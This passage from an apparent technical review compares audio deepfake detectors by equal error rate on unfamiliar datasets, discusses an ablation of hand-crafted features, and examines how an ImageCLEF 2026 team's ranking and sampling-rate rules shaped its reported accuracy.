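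These models need more computing power. WavLM-Large, another model of this kind, has about 316 million parameters. In Bird and Lotfi's test, XGBoost took only 0.004 milliseconds to classify the features of one second of audio, not counting the time to compute those features.

### Results on unfamiliar datasets

A detector that learns from raw audio can still perform poorly on new recordings. AASIST, the neural detector whose EER rose from 0.83% on the 2019 test data to 34.8% on In-the-Wild, learned its features from the 2019 training data alone. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different EER for AASIST on In-the-Wild, 43.0%. It also reports 21.6% on Fake-or-Real and 51.1%, no better than guessing, on ADD 2022, a Mandarin challenge dataset.

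Detectors with self-supervised models do far better in the same situation. One is from *BreathNet* (Ye, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which adjusted XLS-R during training instead of freezing it. All the detectors below were trained on ASVspoof 2019 data, and Won's training data also included that year's replayed recordings. The figures are EERs.

| Detector | 2019 test set | 2021 deepfake data | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 |
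|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-frequency cepstral baseline | 8.1% | 25.3% | – | – |
| AASIST | 0.8% | 17.0% | 34.8% or 43.0% | 35.5% |
| Won (WavLM and hand-crafted features) | 1.9% | 6.2% | – | 12.6% |
| Beheshti and colleagues (frozen XLS-R) | 3.2% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 11.0% |
| Ye and colleagues (adjusted XLS-R) | 0.2% | 1.9% | 4.7% | – |

AASIST does better than the frozen XLS-R detector on the 2019 test set, but its error on In-the-Wild is at least seven times that of the XLS-R detector. Beheshti and colleagues produced an even sharper contrast by deliberately choosing poor layers of XLS-R. One such detector had an EER of 0.39% on the 2019 development set and an average of 25.3% on five other datasets.

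The frozen XLS-R detector is probably a little less accurate than reported, because the researchers chose its layers partly by their accuracy on the datasets they later used for testing. The effect seems small, since replacing layers with others at a similar depth changed the average error very little.

They blame the 11.0% EER on ASVspoof 5 on adversarial perturbations, small changes that the organisers added to some test recordings to mislead detectors. Their evidence is that the EER was only 0.86% on the development set, which they describe as having the same synthesis methods without the perturbations. But according to Ye and colleagues, the two sets contain different synthesis algorithms. The organisers also passed the test recordings through codecs. The perturbations may therefore explain only part of the gap.

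Training on more varied data lowers the errors further. Cui and colleagues built a detector on Whisper, a speech recognition network, and trained it on about 709,000 English and Chinese recordings, with fakes from many tools. Its average EER was 1.5% on five datasets it had not trained on, and 0.49% on Fake-or-Real. Ahmad and colleagues' best classifier had an EER of 7.3% after training on Fake-or-Real itself, although the two groups may have used different versions of the dataset.

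The new components that Cui and colleagues propose account for only the smaller part of this success. The same network without them, trained on the same data, already had an average EER of 2.2%.

The comparison of 29 systems also shows that a detector can do well on some datasets and badly on another. MoLEx, for example, had an EER of 0.03% on In-the-Wild and 0.18% on Fake-or-Real, but 31.9% on ADD 2022. The developers used different training data and did not always disclose them, so some of the very low error rates may also be due to training on recordings similar to the test data.

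Large networks can still fail on speech from a single new synthesiser. Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, tested four detectors on speech mixed with background sounds. One used XLS-R, one used Whisper, and two used Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound as input. On fake speech from sources in the training data, the detectors' EERs were between 3% and 10%. On speech from SoulX-Podcast, a podcast-style generator absent from the training data, they were between 37% and 50%.

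Ge and colleagues link this failure to earlier findings that detectors trained mostly on neutral, read speech do poorly on expressive speech. These tests used genuine background sound. Replacing it with synthetic sound lowered the errors on SoulX-Podcast to between 16% and 20%, apparently because it gave the detectors something other than the speech to recognise.

In the same experiment, Ge and colleagues filtered out one frequency band at a time, which gives some idea of where in the spectrum a learned detector finds its evidence. Removing everything below 800 Hz hurt the XLS-R detector most, raising its EER on fake speech from 21% to 33%. This band contains the lower harmonics of the voice and much of a vowel's energy. Short-time energy does not measure how that energy is distributed across frequencies, so it cannot replace the information the network uses.

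### Removing the hand-crafted features from a combined detector

Some developers combine a self-supervised model with hand-crafted features, expecting each to capture information the other misses. Won tested this by building such a detector and then switching off its hand-crafted part.

The detector used 152 hand-crafted values per recording. Nine described the voice source, including jitter and shimmer, and seven described the phase of the spectrum. Another 120 were the means and spreads of 60 cepstral coefficients, and 16 summarised the energy in eight frequency bands. The set did not include zero-crossing rate or average amplitude, and its band energies are only distantly related to the short-time energy of a whole frame. It is therefore a much stronger set of features than the one from 2010.

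Won divided the 152 values into six groups. Each group set the weights for its own mix of 13 WavLM-Large layers. The final classifier received the average of these six mixes and a plain average of the layers. To switch off the hand-crafted branch, Won set the averaged mix to zero in the finished detector without retraining it.

| Type of attack | EER, complete detector | EER, branch switched off | Change in percentage points |
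|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic and converted speech | 2.19% | 1.52% | −0.67 |
| Replayed recordings | 2.00% | 2.76% | +0.76 |

Both changes are small. With 2,000 human recordings for each type of attack, they amount to about 13 and 15 recordings at the equal-error threshold. But they are unlikely to be chance, because when Won randomly resampled the test recordings 2,000 times, each change went in the same direction every time.

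For synthetic speech, the hand-crafted branch did the most harm on the synthesis method that was hardest to detect. That method had an EER of 8.95%, which fell by 2.65 points when the branch was removed. Won argues that WavLM already represents the traces of modern synthesis, so a short hand-crafted summary mostly adds noise.

Won argues that WavLM tends to suppress the traces that replay leaves, since its training favours similar outputs for the same words recorded through different microphones. The cepstral and band-energy features keep these traces but help only in familiar conditions. The detector had an EER of 40% on the 2021 replay data, which was recorded in real rooms with different equipment, and the other systems Won lists had EERs between 38% and 49%.

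The design of the experiment leaves some doubt about this explanation. In Won's formulas, the hand-crafted values only decide how to mix the WavLM layers and never reach the final classifier directly, so setting the mix to zero also removes information that came from WavLM. The classifier was also never given a zero in that position during training, which could by itself raise the error. Either effect may explain part of the 0.76 points for replay. The error for synthetic speech fell despite both effects, which makes it more convincing that the branch was unnecessary.

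Won also compared separately trained versions on a development set of unfamiliar recordings. The hand-crafted features alone had an EER of 17.6%, WavLM alone 1.40%, and a simple combination of the two 1.31%. Won considers the difference between the last two too small to matter.

Adding information about the spectrum has helped more in other work. Won cites an earlier study in which cepstral features lowered the EER of a self-supervised detector on ASVspoof 5 from 23.9% to 18.1%. Rather than hand-crafted features, Ye and colleagues added band-pass filters whose frequency limits the network learns during training. Removing the filters raised the EER on In-the-Wild from 4.7% to 6.0% but hardly changed it on the 2019 test set.

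Ye and colleagues also used the knowledge that synthesisers often reproduce breathing poorly. During training, a separate program marked the breaths in each recording, and the detector gave those moments extra weight. Without this step, the EER on In-the-Wild rose to 6.2%. The researchers did not have to choose in advance which numerical property of a breath reveals synthetic speech.

Hand-crafted features also appeal to developers because they seem to make decisions explainable. Won checked whether the layers the combined detector weighted most heavily were also those whose removal hurt its performance most. This was largely true for replay, with a rank correlation of 0.62. For synthetic speech the correlation was −0.28, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the weights did not explain the decisions.

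### Simple features as a diagnostic tool in ImageCLEF 2026

Kim and colleagues used both the old features and the new networks in their ImageCLEF entry, but for different purposes. They also entered the contest's speech generation task, and built six small detectors to examine their own synthetic speech. One used pitch, RMS energy, zero-crossing rate and the share of voiced sound. The others used cepstral coefficients, spectral measurements or simple statistics of the waveform.

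The team did not submit any of these six detectors and gives no separate result for the one that uses energy and zero crossings. In its tests, the AUC of the hand-crafted detectors ranged from 0.76 to 0.98, depending on the vocoder. Kim and colleagues cite the fragility of one cue as a reason for moving to learned features. That cue was the cepstral coefficient whose average change had opposite signs in human speech and F5-TTS output.

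For the detection task they combined four pretrained networks. WavLM and XLS-R are self-supervised, and the other two were trained to recognise speakers. A separate logistic regression converted each network's output into a probability that the clip was fake, and the final score was a weighted average of the four. The training set was small, with 480 human clips and 2,400 synthetic ones that the team made itself.

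| Test recordings | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Fakes made by the participating teams | 100% |
| Fakes made by the organisers | 97.2% |
| Human recordings from the organisers' public data | 100% |
| Human recordings held out by the organisers | 88.75% |

The perfect result on the participants' fakes is partly due to how the team turned scores into decisions. The team expected most of the 11,520 test files to be fake, so it ranked them all and labelled only the 960 least suspicious as human. A bank or website that judges each recording as it arrives cannot rank it against thousands of others, and it may receive a far smaller share of fakes.

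The team also labelled every file with a sampling rate other than 16 kHz as fake, which covered 1,440 files, or 12.5% of the test set. This rule relies on a property of the file and would stop working once other teams converted their output to 16 kHz. Kim and colleagues did not report scores without the rule, because they did not have the correct labels.

Detectors that do well in a developer's own tests may also miss synthetic speech that an attacker has altered, as the team found in the generation task.

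The sampling-rate rule may also account for many of the rejected human recordings. Kim and colleagues rejected 11.25% of the held-out human recordings, which they note is close to the 12.5% of all files that the rule covered. If some of the held-out recordings had other sampling rates, the rule would have rejected them whatever the four networks found in the speech. The team calls this a hypothesis because it could not check their sampling rates.
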